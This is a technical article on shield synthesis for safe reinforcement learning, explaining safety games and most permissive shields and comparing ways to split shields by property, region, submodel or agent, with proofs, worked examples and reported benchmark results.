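# Compositional and factored shield synthesis for systems with many properties or many agents

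## Shields, safety games and why one large shield is costly

A shield is a component that restricts or corrects a controller's actions so that the system never violates a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. The controller is often trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from the specification and a model of how the system can behave. The shield then runs alongside the controller while the system operates.

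In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It searches for a policy, a rule from states to actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Trial and error can be dangerous because the agent has to try actions before it has learned their consequences. Even a trained agent can pick a bad action. Penalizing crashes makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out.

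Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Bloem and others had proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. The learner pursues reward while the shield, a separate component, enforces safety, so the safety guarantee holds from the first training step.

### Before the choice or after it

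A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, and the agent picks from it. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) compare pre-shields and post-shields in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the learner, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several popular ones do. A post-shield works with almost any learner or policy, including a finished policy that won't be retrained. However, when a post-shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the designer must decide which of the two actions gets the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward its substitute earned. The second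 option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Neither option guarantees that the final policy will avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In their 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path.

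Both kinds of shield rest on the same list of safe actions. Computing that list is the hard part.

### The safety game

An action that does no immediate harm can still lead to disaster later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so checking only the next state would catch the danger too late. Shield synthesis accounts for later states by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which includes everything outside the agent's control.

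A safety game consists of a finite set of states S, a set of actions A for the agent, a set of moves E for the environment, a transition function δ and a set F of safe states. In state s, the agent picks an action a, the environment picks a move e, and the game passes to δ(s, a, e). The agent wins if the play stays in F forever. An MDP becomes such a game if we drop its probabilities and let the environment pick any possible outcome. The agent must then guard against a one-in-a-million gust of wind as much as against likely conditions. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this can be overly conservative, and some shields bound the probability of a violation instead.

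The basic step is the controllable predecessor. For a set of states X,

CPre(X) = { s : some action a has δ(s, a, e) ∈ X for every environment move e }.

CPre(X) is the set of states from which the agent can force the play into X in one step. The computation starts with the set of safe states, W₀ = F, and repeats Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ). Each round discards the states where every action might lead out of the current set. Since the set only shrinks and the state space S is finite, it eventually stops changing. The final set is the winning region W, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the play in W whatever the environment does.

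As a small example, suppose a rover moves on a slope divided into cells numbered from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. Cell 4 is a ravine and the only unsafe state. "Climb" moves the rover up one cell (or leaves it at 0), and "descend" moves it down one. The ground is loose on cells 2 and 3, where the environment may make the rover slip two cells further down, but never past cell 4.

| Cell | Climb leads to | Descend leads to | Removed |
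|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | never |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | never |
| 2 | 1, or 3 after a slip | 3, or 4 after a slip | round 2 |
| 3 | 2, or 4 after a slip | 4 | round 1 |

The iteration begins with W₀ = {0, 1, 2, 3}. In round 1, cell 3 drops out because both of its actions can end in the ravine. Cell 2 stays because climbing from it leads to 1 or 3, which are both still in the set. In round 2, climbing from cell 2 can lead outside the set, so cell 2 drops out as well. Round 3 changes nothing, so W = {0, 1}. The shield allows both actions in cell 0 and only "climb" in cell 1. It blocks the descent to cell 2 even though cell 2 is itself safe and a rover there is at least two steps from the ravine if it climbs.

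A sensible implementation re-examines a state only when one of its successors has been removed, so the total work is linear in the number of transitions (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023, *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*). When a shield takes a lot of computation to synthesize, the reason is usually the size of the game rather than the algorithm.

### Why there is a single best shield

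Many shields are correct for the rover, including a nearly useless one that allows only "climb" everywhere. But in any safety game the agent can win, there is a correct shield that allows every action allowed by any other correct shield.

A finite safety game has a unique most permissive shield. Suppose each shield covers a set of safe states, allows at least one action in each of them, and allows only actions that lead back into that set. The union of two such shields allows, in each state, every action that either shield covering that state allows. Any such action comes from one of the two shields, so the next state is in that shield's set, where at least one action is again available. The same argument applies at every step, so play never leaves the safe states and the union is correct. Since a finite game has finitely many such shields, the union of them all is also correct, and it is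 the most permissive. It is unique because two most permissive shields would each have to allow everything the other does.

The iteration finds exactly this shield. Every state that a correct shield covers survives each round, because it has an action that keeps the play among the covered states. All these states therefore lie in W, as does every state the shield's actions lead to. Memory doesn't help, because whether safety is still possible depends only on the current state. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proves the corresponding theorem about interference, that the shield built from W interferes with any agent only in situations where every correct shield would.

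Alshiekh and colleagues argue for the same conclusion using the MDP. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could respond to that action with a finite sequence of moves, all consistent with the model, that ends in a violation whatever the agent does next. Consider an MDP that gives positive probability to every outcome the model permits. In that MDP, the blocked action has a positive probability of leading to a violation, and no observation so far rules that MDP out.

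A rover that descends to cell 2 may, by luck, find firm ground and climb back without touching the ravine. Cano Córdoba points out that an earlier definition of minimal interference would have required a shield to allow such runs, because they contain no violation. No correct shield can do this, since it must allow or block the descent before the ground slips or holds.

The argument does not hold for liveness requirements, which demand that something good eventually happens. Cano Córdoba gives an example with two actions, a and b, and the requirement that a occur at least once. For any k, a shield that allows b for the first k steps and then requires a is correct. None of these shields is the best, because one with a larger k always interferes less. Their union allows b forever, which violates the requirement. A step-by-step check never finds this fault, because any finite string of b's can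 still be followed by an a.

The same thing happens in parity games, whose winning conditions can encode any requirement in linear temporal logic. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz found in *Permissive strategies* that these games may have no winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all the others. They instead use one that includes the behaviours of all memoryless winning strategies, which depend only on the current state.

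A deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety property, because a missed deadline can be detected after finitely many steps. It also increases the number of states. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015), a forerunner of shielding, tried this on a 3-by-3 grid where a robot had to avoid another robot and keep returning to one of two cells. It added a counter for the moves since the last visit. Raising the counter limit from 4 to 20 increased the best discounted reward from 8.09 to 9.86 and the learning time from about 10 seconds to 276 seconds.

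### From formulas to monitors

So far the specification has been a set of bad states. Most real specifications involve time, and engineers usually write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Playing the safety game on an LTL formula requires first translating it into a monitor automaton, a finite machine that reads the run one step at a time and moves to an error state once a violation is certain.

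Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank of 100 litres as their running example. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to spare the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds. One part of the formula covers closing: always, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A monitor for this part needs five states:

- "open", where the last reading was open;
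- "two to go", just after the valve closes;
- "one to go", one step later;
- "free", where the valve may open again (also the starting state);
- "error", which the monitor enters if the valve opens from "two to go" or "one to go".

The model of the tank's water level does not include these obligations, so the game has to track both. The product construction does this by making each game state a pair of a model state and a monitor state. The two advance together, and the safe pairs are those without an error. The tank's product game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds and lets in up to two litres a second, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100.

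With k properties, each state of the product game combines a model state with one state from each of the k monitors. Each further property therefore multiplies the number of possible combinations by the number of states in its monitor.

### The count

Take a model with 1,000 states and eight properties, each with a five-state monitor like the one for the valve. A monolithic shield, computed for the full specification in one game, has up to

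1,000 × 5⁸ = 390,625,000

product states. Eight separate games, each with the model and a single monitor, have 8 × 1,000 × 5 = 40,000 between them, nearly ten thousand times fewer. A ninth property would add 5,000 states to the separate games and more than 1.5 billion to the single one.

These figures are upper bounds. Merging all error combinations into one state, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, leaves 1,000 × 4⁸, or about 65.5 million, states plus the error state. When monitors watch the same events, some combinations of their states also can't occur. The valve rules for closing and opening have sixteen error-free combinations, but only seven are possible. Properties about unrelated events don't reduce the count this way. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, so the eight-property game is feasible, but a twelve-property game,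 with up to 244 billion states, is probably too large.

Abstraction also helps, because a shield's model can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's delivery address. But a single shield must keep every feature that any of its properties depends on, even if the other seven don't, whereas a component shield for one property can drop the rest. However, shields computed separately may conflict, meaning that in some state each shield allows at least one action but no action is allowed by all of them.

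Adding agents is worse than adding properties. Wen and colleagues measured the growth with two robots on a square grid, one trying not to collide with the other. With the unsafe moves removed, the game had 120 states on a 3-by-3 grid and 19,440 on a 10-by-10 grid. The time to extract the most permissive strategy rose from 0.10 to 300 seconds. That is 3,000 times as long for 162 times as many states, so the linear bound predicts actual running times poorly.

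Ten agents with 100 local states each together have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, not counting those added by monitors. Storing one bit per state to record whether it is in the winning region would take 12.5 exabytes. If each agent has five actions, every joint state also has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions to check. Ten single-agent games would have only 1,000 states in total, but a game that records only one agent's position cannot express the requirement that two agents must not collide.

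## Choosing what to split and what must hold afterwards

A middle course between ten single-agent games and one game for all ten agents is to solve a separate game for each of the 45 pairs. If each agent has 100 local states, a pair has 10,000, so the 45 games have 450,000 states in total, compared with 10²⁰ for the joint game. With five actions per agent, a pair has 25 joint actions in each state, so the 45 games have 11.25 million combinations of state and joint action. If the agents are all alike, one pair game is enough, because its shield also fits the other 44 pairs.

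A pair game can express that two agents must not collide. But even if every pair can stay safe, an agent may be unable to satisfy all its pair shields at once. Suppose three drones fly towards the same crossing, and each must pass it either high or low. Any two of them can pass safely if one goes high and the other low, so each pair shield lets its two drones approach. When all three arrive together, every pair shield requires its two drones to choose different heights, which is impossible for three drones with only two heights. A monolithic shield would have held one drone back some steps earlier. Games for triples of agents would also prevent this conflict, but they would require solving 120 games with a million states each.

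A good split therefore has to make the games small and also leave parts that work together.

### Four ways to split

Splitting by property gives each requirement its own game. How much this saves depends on which variables the properties share. The game for one property needs the variables in its cone of influence, which are those that appear in the property, those that influence them at the next step, and so on until no new variables are added. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that splits circuit specifications automatically and uses cones of influence to shrink the parts. The program found a split for 351 of 674 benchmarks, with a median of 21 parts. In one family of problems, the controller must multiply two Boolean matrices. Each cell of the result depends on only one row and one column, so the cones are small.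 The split algorithm solved all 75 instances, while the ordinary one solved 36.

A split by region divides the state space, and each shield covers whichever agents are in its part. This suits systems where agents affect each other only at close range. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) divided several grid maps into 3-by-3 blocks with a shield for each. They could not compute a single central shield for more than two agents on those maps. In a separate navigation task, regional shields kept four agents free of collisions for 20,000 training episodes. The shields must coordinate at run time because an agent crossing a border passes from one shield to another. The researchers also had to choose the blocks by hand.

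Regions can also help a single agent that cannot observe its exact state. Its shield must handle sets of possible states, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so halving the number of states can reduce the work by much more than half. For this reason, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a maze into quadrants in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*.

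They also suggest splitting by submodel, such as separating fuel tracking from collision avoidance, or an agent's position from a moving obstacle's. Each submodel keeps one group of variables and drops the rest. This works well when the groups hardly influence each other. When they influence each other more, the submodel has to allow for every effect the dropped variables could have, which makes its shield more cautious. If it leaves out an effect, the safety guarantee no longer covers the real system. The groups can overlap. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) combines the maximal safety controllers of overlapping submodels (control theory's counterpart of most permissive shields) without building the composed model, and proves the result safe under one assumption.

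Splitting by agent gives each agent its own shield, which restricts only that agent's actions. The set of actions the shield currently allows is the agent's local mask. Splitting this way is the natural choice when agents cannot communicate at run time, but each agent must be able to work out its current mask from what it observes. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) explicitly requires this. A robot cannot work out its mask without a message if the mask depends on the position of another robot that it cannot see.

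Computing a separate shield for each agent can be much faster than computing one central shield. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, shielded a platoon of cars in which each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. For three cars, with the environment driving the front one, the central shield took 78 minutes and the per-car shields took 3 seconds. This comparison used a gap limit of 50 instead of 200, because at 200 the central computation was less than 3% complete when the researchers stopped it after 12 hours.

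| Split by | Suits | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | properties that share few variables | other properties' monitors and variables | a state with no action that all shields allow |
| Region | agents or hazards that matter only nearby | distant states and agents | disagreement at borders, crowded regions |
| Submodel | groups of variables that hardly influence each other | the variables of the other groups | missed influences or excess caution, conflicts over a common action |
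| Agent | agents that cannot communicate | unobserved variables and joint actions | local shields that do not exist or are too strict |

Designers can combine these splits, for instance by giving each agent one shield per property. A reasonable order of decisions is:

1. Estimate the size of the full game. If a solver can handle it, compute one shield and stop, since no correct composition allows more.
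2. Work out each property's cone of influence. If the cones are small and overlap little, split by property.
3. If the game for one property is still too large and there is a single controller, look for regions with local dangers or for groups of variables that hardly influence each other.
4. If there are several agents, establish what each one observes and whether they can communicate. Split by region if they can and meet only rarely. Split by agent if they cannot.
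5. Check the condition below. If it fails, repair the component shields or merge some of the parts.

### The condition every composed shield must meet

A composed shield must keep the system in safe states and always allow at least one action. A single condition combines both requirements and applies to all four splits.

Let M(s) be the set of actions that all component shields allow in state s. With one shield per agent, these are joint actions, and a joint action is in M(s) if each agent's part of it is in that agent's mask. If a shield has memory, s includes that memory. As before, δ is the transition function.

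The composition is safe and non-blocking from an initial state s₀ exactly when there is a set W of safe states such that

- s₀ is in W;
- M(s) is non-empty for every s in W;
- δ(s, a, e) is in W for every s in W, every a in M(s) and every environment move e.

For the proof, suppose first that such a set W exists. The run starts in W. Whenever it is in W, at least one action is available, and whichever one the controller picks, the next state is again in W. By induction the run never leaves W, so it never reaches an unsafe state or a state where M(s) is empty.

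Conversely, suppose the composition is safe and non-blocking. Let W be the set of states reachable from s₀ using only actions in M. Then s₀ is in W. Every state s in W is safe because the composition is safe, and M(s) is non-empty because the composition is non-blocking. Any successor of a state in W under an action in M is also reachable, so it is also in W.

Every action in M(s) must keep the play inside W, because the controller may pick any of them, whereas the winning region of a safety game needs only *some* such action at each state. This makes the check simpler than solving a game. Since the masks are already fixed, it is enough to search forward from s₀ for an unsafe state or an empty M(s). If the search finds neither, the states it visited form the smallest possible W.

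In the example of the rover on the slope, the ravine shield allows both moves on cell 0 and only "climb" on cell 1. Suppose a second rule forbids the rover from spending two steps in a row on cell 0. The shield for this rule blocks only "climb" on cell 0, because climbing there leaves the rover in place. Then M(0) = {descend} and M(1) = {climb}, so the rover shuttles between the two cells forever, and W = {0, 1} meets the condition. If a stricter rule instead forbids the rover from ever entering cell 0, and the rover starts on cell 1, the new shield allows only "descend" there. The ravine shield allows only "climb" there, so M(1) is empty and no W containing cell 1 meets the condition.

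Published theorems cover different parts of this condition. Brorholt and colleagues compose two shields only if they share an allowed action in every state of the model. This is more than the condition requires, since an empty M(s) is harmless in a state the system never reaches. Carr and colleagues intersect the action sets of their submodels' shields and prove that no allowed run reaches an unsafe state. Their proof does not establish that the intersection is never empty, so the theorem could hold even if the agent reached a state with no allowed action.

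### Shared actions and separate actions

Which part of the condition is hard to meet depends on whether the component shields restrict the same action.

Property shields can keep their guarantees when combined. Suppose shield i allows the set of actions Mᵢ(s) in state s and keeps the play in its winning region Wᵢ. The combined shield allows M(s), the intersection of the sets Mᵢ(s). Any action in M(s) is also in every Mᵢ(s), so it keeps the play in every Wᵢ. Every property therefore holds as long as an action remains, and the only thing left to check is that M(s) never becomes empty.

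The winning regions alone are not enough to determine that. Brenguier and colleagues prove that the winning region for the full specification lies inside the intersection of the local ones, but the intersection can be larger. It can contain states from which the controller could satisfy each property separately but not all of them together, such as the state in which three drones are already committed to the crossing. Repairing a conflict means removing these states and the actions that lead to them.

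When each agent has its own shield, each shield restricts only that agent's part of the joint action. M(s) is therefore an action rectangle, the set of all joint actions that take one action from each agent's mask. If three agents have masks with two, one and three actions, M(s) contains 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 joint actions. M(s) is never empty as long as every mask allows at least one action.

This relies on Adalat and colleagues' modelling assumption that the actions available to each agent do not depend on what the others choose at the same moment. Suppose two robots share one charging socket, and the model rules out both plugging in at once. If each robot's mask contains only "plug in", both masks are non-empty but no joint action is possible. The designer can avoid this by letting both robots try to plug in at once in the model and marking the result as unsafe.

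The hard part for agent shields is making every combination in the rectangle safe. In an example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. Neither agent knows what the other will pick. A unilateral mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, so it leaves each agent with only 0. This is safe but too strict, because it excludes (1, 0), which earns the highest reward.

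Unilateral masks may also fail to exist. Suppose each of two agents controls a valve, and exactly one valve must be open. Either action is unsafe if the other agent does the same, so both unilateral masks are empty, even though the system stays safe if agent 1 always opens its valve and agent 2 always closes its own. In three of the six benchmarks that Adalat and colleagues used, the chosen safety specification had no shield made of such masks.

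If every agent can observe the full state, suitable masks exist whenever a monolithic shield does. In each winning state, the designer can pick one safe joint action and give each agent a mask that allows only its own part of that action. A single joint action is a rectangle, so the condition holds, but the agents have no freedom to choose. When a monolithic shield exists, local shields are therefore impossible only if the agents see too little to follow such a plan or the designer requires unilateral masks. A contract relaxes the second requirement by having each agent guarantee something that the others' shields can rely on.

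Shields for different regions or submodels may restrict the same agent's move or different agents' moves. A fuel shield and a collision shield both restrict the same rover's next move, so they can conflict just as property shields can. Regional shields mostly restrict different agents, but at a border two of them restrict the same move. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' scheme, a crossing counts as "leave" in one shield and "join" in the other, and both must allow it. If either blocks it, the agent performs a default action such as "stay". The shield that the agent was about to leave must therefore guarantee safety even if the agent remains.

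### When splitting gains little

Sometimes one property couples all the variables. If ten robots share a limit on total power, the cone of influence of that limit includes all ten, so the game for this one property is the full game. Giving each robot a fixed tenth of the power would separate them completely, but then no robot could draw more than its share while the others are idle.

Weaker coupling can still reduce the gain from splitting. Brenguier and colleagues tested a washing system in which some tanks must not fill at the same time and one light must be on whenever any tank holds water. Splitting raised the number of solved instances from 132 to 152 out of 256, a much smaller improvement than for the matrices. On 108 specifications for an arbiter of the AMBA bus, which connects components on a chip, the ordinary algorithm solved 106, while the three compositional ones each solved between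 76 and 93. The researchers recommend running all the algorithms in parallel. Across the whole benchmark set, the compositional ones solved 20 problems that the ordinary one could not.

Splitting may not save time on small problems either, because it adds overhead. For the smallest maze that Carr and colleagues tried, with 37 states, synthesizing the shield whole took one second and synthesizing it in parts took two. With 101 states, it took 598 seconds whole and 55 seconds in parts.

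Splitting a shield by region works poorly when agents meet often. A shield for a 5-by-5 block must account for every agent that may be there at once. If each agent is either on one of the 25 cells or outside the block, k agents have 26ᵏ combinations of positions. That is 676 for two agents, about 457,000 for four and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for ten. Brorholt and colleagues object to regional shields for this reason, arguing that such shields scale well only if very few agents ever interact.

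Finally, checking the condition can require building the product that the split was meant to avoid, because W consists of states of the whole system. Adalat and colleagues certify their shields on a product of the full environment and one monitor for each agent's promise. Their agents can then act without a central controller, but the computation beforehand still grows with the joint state space. The compositional algorithms of Brenguier and colleagues also return to the global game after solving the small ones, although by then they can discard every state that is losing in some part. *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (2020) instead builds the controller from the bottom up, and in a six-state example it produces the same maximal controller as the direct method.

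A designer can avoid the global check only by proving the condition from local facts. For property shields, a common fallback action is enough. If every shield allows "stay" throughout its own winning region, then "stay" belongs to M(s) wherever those regions overlap, so M(s) is never empty there. The designer can check each shield separately. The three drones had no such action because each had to pass the crossing either high or low.

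## One shield per safety property: conflicts and their repair

A fallback action shared by all the property shields rules out conflicts in advance, but many systems have no such action. The designer then has to search for conflicts and repair them. The repair uses the same backward computation that solves a safety game, but starts from the finished component shields.

### The procedure

Suppose for now that each property forbids certain states of one shared model, so that every component game has the same states, actions and transition function δ. The procedure has five steps:

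1. Solve the safety game for each property i. This gives its winning region Wᵢ and, for each state s in Wᵢ, the set Mᵢ(s) of actions that its most permissive shield allows.
2. Keep the states that lie in every Wᵢ. In each of them, keep the actions that every shield allows. Call this set M(s).
3. Delete every state in which M(s) is empty.
4. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted state under some environment move.
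5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

Steps 3 to 5, known as deadlock removal, always end because the game is finite.

A system with five states and two actions is enough to show a conflict. From s0, action a leads to s1 and b leads to s2. From s1, a leads to x, which property 1 forbids, and b leads to y, which property 2 forbids. In s2, x and y, both actions leave the state unchanged.

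| State | Shield 1 allows | Shield 2 allows | Both allow | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a, b | a, b | a, b | b |
| s1 | b | a | nothing | deleted |
| s2 | a, b | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| x | not covered | a, b | not covered | not covered |
| y | a, b | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Both shields keep s1, shield 1 because the system can go on to y, which property 1 permits, and shield 2 because the system can go on to x. The shields allow no common action at s1, so step 3 deletes it. Step 4 then deletes action a at s0. Action b is still available at s0, so the next round changes nothing.

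The two winning regions intersect in {s0, s1, s2}, but the winning region for both properties together is {s0, s2}. Without the repair, both shields would let the system take action a at s0, which leads to s1, where it would have no allowed action.

If the properties have monitors, each state in this procedure combines a model state with a state of every monitor. Intersecting the masks at run time still takes little computation, because each shield looks up only its own monitor. The repair takes more, because a conflict can depend on several monitors at once, but it only has to consider the combinations that the forward search from the initial state visits. Control theorists use similar searches to test supervisors, which disable events in a plant.

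### Why the result equals the monolithic shield

Let W* be the winning region for all the properties together, and let M*(s) be the set of actions that the most permissive monolithic shield allows in state s. The repaired shield equals this monolithic shield if every component shield is most permissive and all of them use the same exact model.

To prove this, we first show that the repair never deletes anything the monolithic shield allows. The monolithic shield enforces all the properties, so it is a correct shield for each property i. Since shield i is the most permissive shield for that property, W* lies inside Wᵢ, and M*(s) lies inside Mᵢ(s) for every s in W*. The intersection in step 2 therefore keeps everything the monolithic shield allows.

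The repair does not later delete any state s in W* or any action in M*(s). Suppose it did, and consider the first such deletion. It cannot remove a state s in W*, because M*(s) contains at least one action and all its actions are still present. It cannot remove an action in M*(s), because that action leads only to states in W*, all of which are still present.

It remains to show that the monolithic shield allows everything the repair leaves. When the repair stops, every remaining state has an action, and every remaining action leads only to remaining states. Each of these states lies in every Wᵢ, so it violates no property. The remaining states and actions therefore form a correct shield for the full specification. The monolithic shield is the most permissive correct shield, so it allows everything this one allows.

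The last part of the argument uses only the correctness of the component shields, so the repaired shield is safe even if its components are too strict. The components need to be maximally permissive only to ensure that the repaired shield is no stricter than necessary.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prove a version of this result that also covers systems with continuous states. They take the most permissive controllers for two safety specifications and intersect their allowed actions. A controller that never gets stuck satisfies both specifications exactly when it stays within that intersection. The result does not hold for shields that only bound the probability of a violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that joining two safe shields of that kind can produce an unsafe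 one.

If the repaired shield runs as a post-shield, it must also choose a substitute for each action it rejects. Corsi and colleagues take the allowed action closest to the rejected one. They note that this may not be the best choice in the long run and that choosing the best substitute remains an open problem.

Some sets of properties need no repair. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give each objective its own agent, and a scheduler picks at random which agent moves next. That agent receives the sets of safe moves from all the others and picks a move from the intersection. The intersection is never empty because the researchers assume that the objectives are "mutually safety-closed", meaning that if a path so far can still be extended to satisfy each objective separately, it can also be extended to satisfy them all together.

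The five-state system violates the assumption, because the path from s0 to s1 can still satisfy either property but not both. For safety properties on a graph with no adversary, the assumption holds exactly when the repair would delete no reachable state, so testing the assumption means searching for conflicts. Avni and colleagues define the assumption for two objectives and extend it to more "by transitivity", but testing every pair is not enough. For example, when the three drones are committed to the crossing, they can satisfy any two of their three pairwise requirements but not all three.

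### What weaker components cost

A component shield may be correct without being most permissive, for example because the solver returned one winning strategy instead of the full set of safe actions. Suppose shield 1 in the five-state system allows only a at s0. It is still correct for property 1, because the system can continue from s1 to y and stay there. But now a is the only action that both shields allow at s0. The repair deletes s1, then action a, and finally s0. This leaves no shield for the initial state, even though b would keep the system safe there.

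A coarse abstraction can create conflicts that the real system does not have. Suppose both shields use a model that omits the variable distinguishing s1 from s2 and so merges them into a single state m. In m, action a may lead to x or back to m, and b may lead to y or back to m. Shield 1 therefore allows only b in m and shield 2 allows only a, so the repair deletes m and then s0, although s2 is harmless whatever the controller does. If only shield 1 uses the merged model, the loss is much smaller. The repaired shield still allows b at s0, though it needlessly forbids a at s2.

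In these examples the system stays safe because the merged model contains every transition of the real one. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested a model without this property on a simulated lunar lander with eight continuous state variables. Their shields can also enforce liveness requirements and adapt when the goals change at run time. They built the lander's shield from a two-dimensional grid and assumed that each action moves the lander by exactly one cell. With a well-chosen setting for how strongly the shield intervenes, the lander landed safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs. This success rate may be useful in practice, but it is not a guarantee.

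### Composing shields while the robot moves

Separate component shields are especially useful when the specification changes during operation. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that moves through unknown terrain and sees obstacles only when they are close. Before the robot starts, the designer writes a finite list of possible safety requirements, each excluding one small patch of ground. The specification at any moment is the conjunction of the requirements for the patches where the robot sees an obstacle. A list of n requirements can therefore produce up to 2ⁿ specifications.

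Computing a shield beforehand for every combination of obstacles the robot might see would take far too long, and computing a new one from scratch whenever the view changes would delay the robot. Corsi and colleagues compute one "atomic" shield beforehand for each of the n requirements, by solving n games. While the robot moves, the program intersects the atomic shields for the obstacles in view and removes the deadlocks. This removal is needed because a robot might be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both.

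The program treats deadlock removal as another safety game. It redirects every action outside the intersection to an artificial sink state, then solves the game of avoiding that state. The solver can ignore all transitions to the sink, so it does less work per round than a computation from scratch and may also need fewer rounds.

The robot's position and heading are continuous, so the program first divides them into a grid. The grid model includes every movement the real robot could make, and some it could not. The shields are therefore safe, but they are most permissive only for the grid. A finer grid allows more safe behaviour but takes longer to compute. The researchers note that some loss of permissiveness is unavoidable, because controlling nonlinear systems to satisfy temporal-logic specifications is undecidable in general.

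### Handing over from one shield to the next

The robot's field of view moves with it, so a new shield has to take over as the robot advances. But the old shield may allow a step to a place where the new one has no safe action.

To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat all unseen ground as unsafe. The robot sees a square centred on itself, and the model surrounds this square with a fence that every atomic shield must avoid. While a shield is in use, it keeps the robot within the area that was visible when the program composed that shield.

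The fence alone does not ensure that a new shield covers the robot's position. The robot may take an allowed step to the right and discover an obstacle that leaves it too little room to manoeuvre within its new field of view. The old shield still covers the robot's position, because it includes ground that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. The robot therefore keeps using the old shield until a new one covers its current position.

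Corsi and colleagues prove that under this rule, every allowed action leads to a safe state where at least one action is again available. The robot must start in a position that its first shield covers, and all obstacles must be stationary, including those it has not yet seen. If an obstacle could move onto ground the robot saw earlier, the old shield might steer the robot into it.

### Tests with a simulated vehicle

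The researchers tested their method on a simulated vehicle with a position and a heading, five speeds (including reverse) and 17 turning rates. Each step lasted 0.1 seconds, and small random disturbances could affect the position and heading. A controller trained by reinforcement learning used the complete map to steer the vehicle towards a goal. The shield's view was limited to a square with sides of length 2, surrounded by a fence 0.3 thick.

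The preparation took between about 3 and 19 minutes on a personal computer, depending on the grid.

| Cell size (x, y, heading) | Building the grid model | Computing the atomic shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Even the coarsest grid divides the visible ground into 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games.

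The researchers ran 70 randomly generated navigation tasks with each grid and compared their method with recomputing the shield from scratch at every step. Composing the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. It was faster than recomputation in almost every task, and the advantage grew as the grid became finer. The speed-up of up to five times is the best result on the finest grid, not an average. No shielded run violated the safety specification, as the proof implies.

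An update that takes a few seconds is much too slow for a vehicle whose steps last 0.1 seconds. The vehicle could keep using its old shield while it computes the new one, because the old shield remains valid among stationary obstacles. But the published algorithm returns no allowed actions until it has computed the new shield. The vehicle also sometimes got stuck during the tests. A safety shield does not prevent this, since a vehicle that stays in a safe place forever satisfies the safety specification.

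### Other responses to a conflict

The repair may delete the initial state. If the component shields are most permissive and the model is exact, this proves that no shield can enforce all the properties from that state, and the designer has to relax the requirements. Other methods skip the repair and handle each conflict at runtime.

One such method is to execute a fixed fallback action, such as braking, whenever the shields have no action in common. This cannot preserve the guarantee if the shields are most permissive and the model is exact. In a conflict, at least one shield forbids braking, and a most permissive shield forbids only actions that let the environment force a violation of its property.

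A fallback can help when the shields are too cautious, as they were when the model merged s1 and s2. The designer then needs a separate proof that the fallback is safe. The old shield in the handover scheme is a fallback with such a proof. If the fallback is an action that the model left out, such as cutting the power, it is better to add it to the model and compute the shields again.

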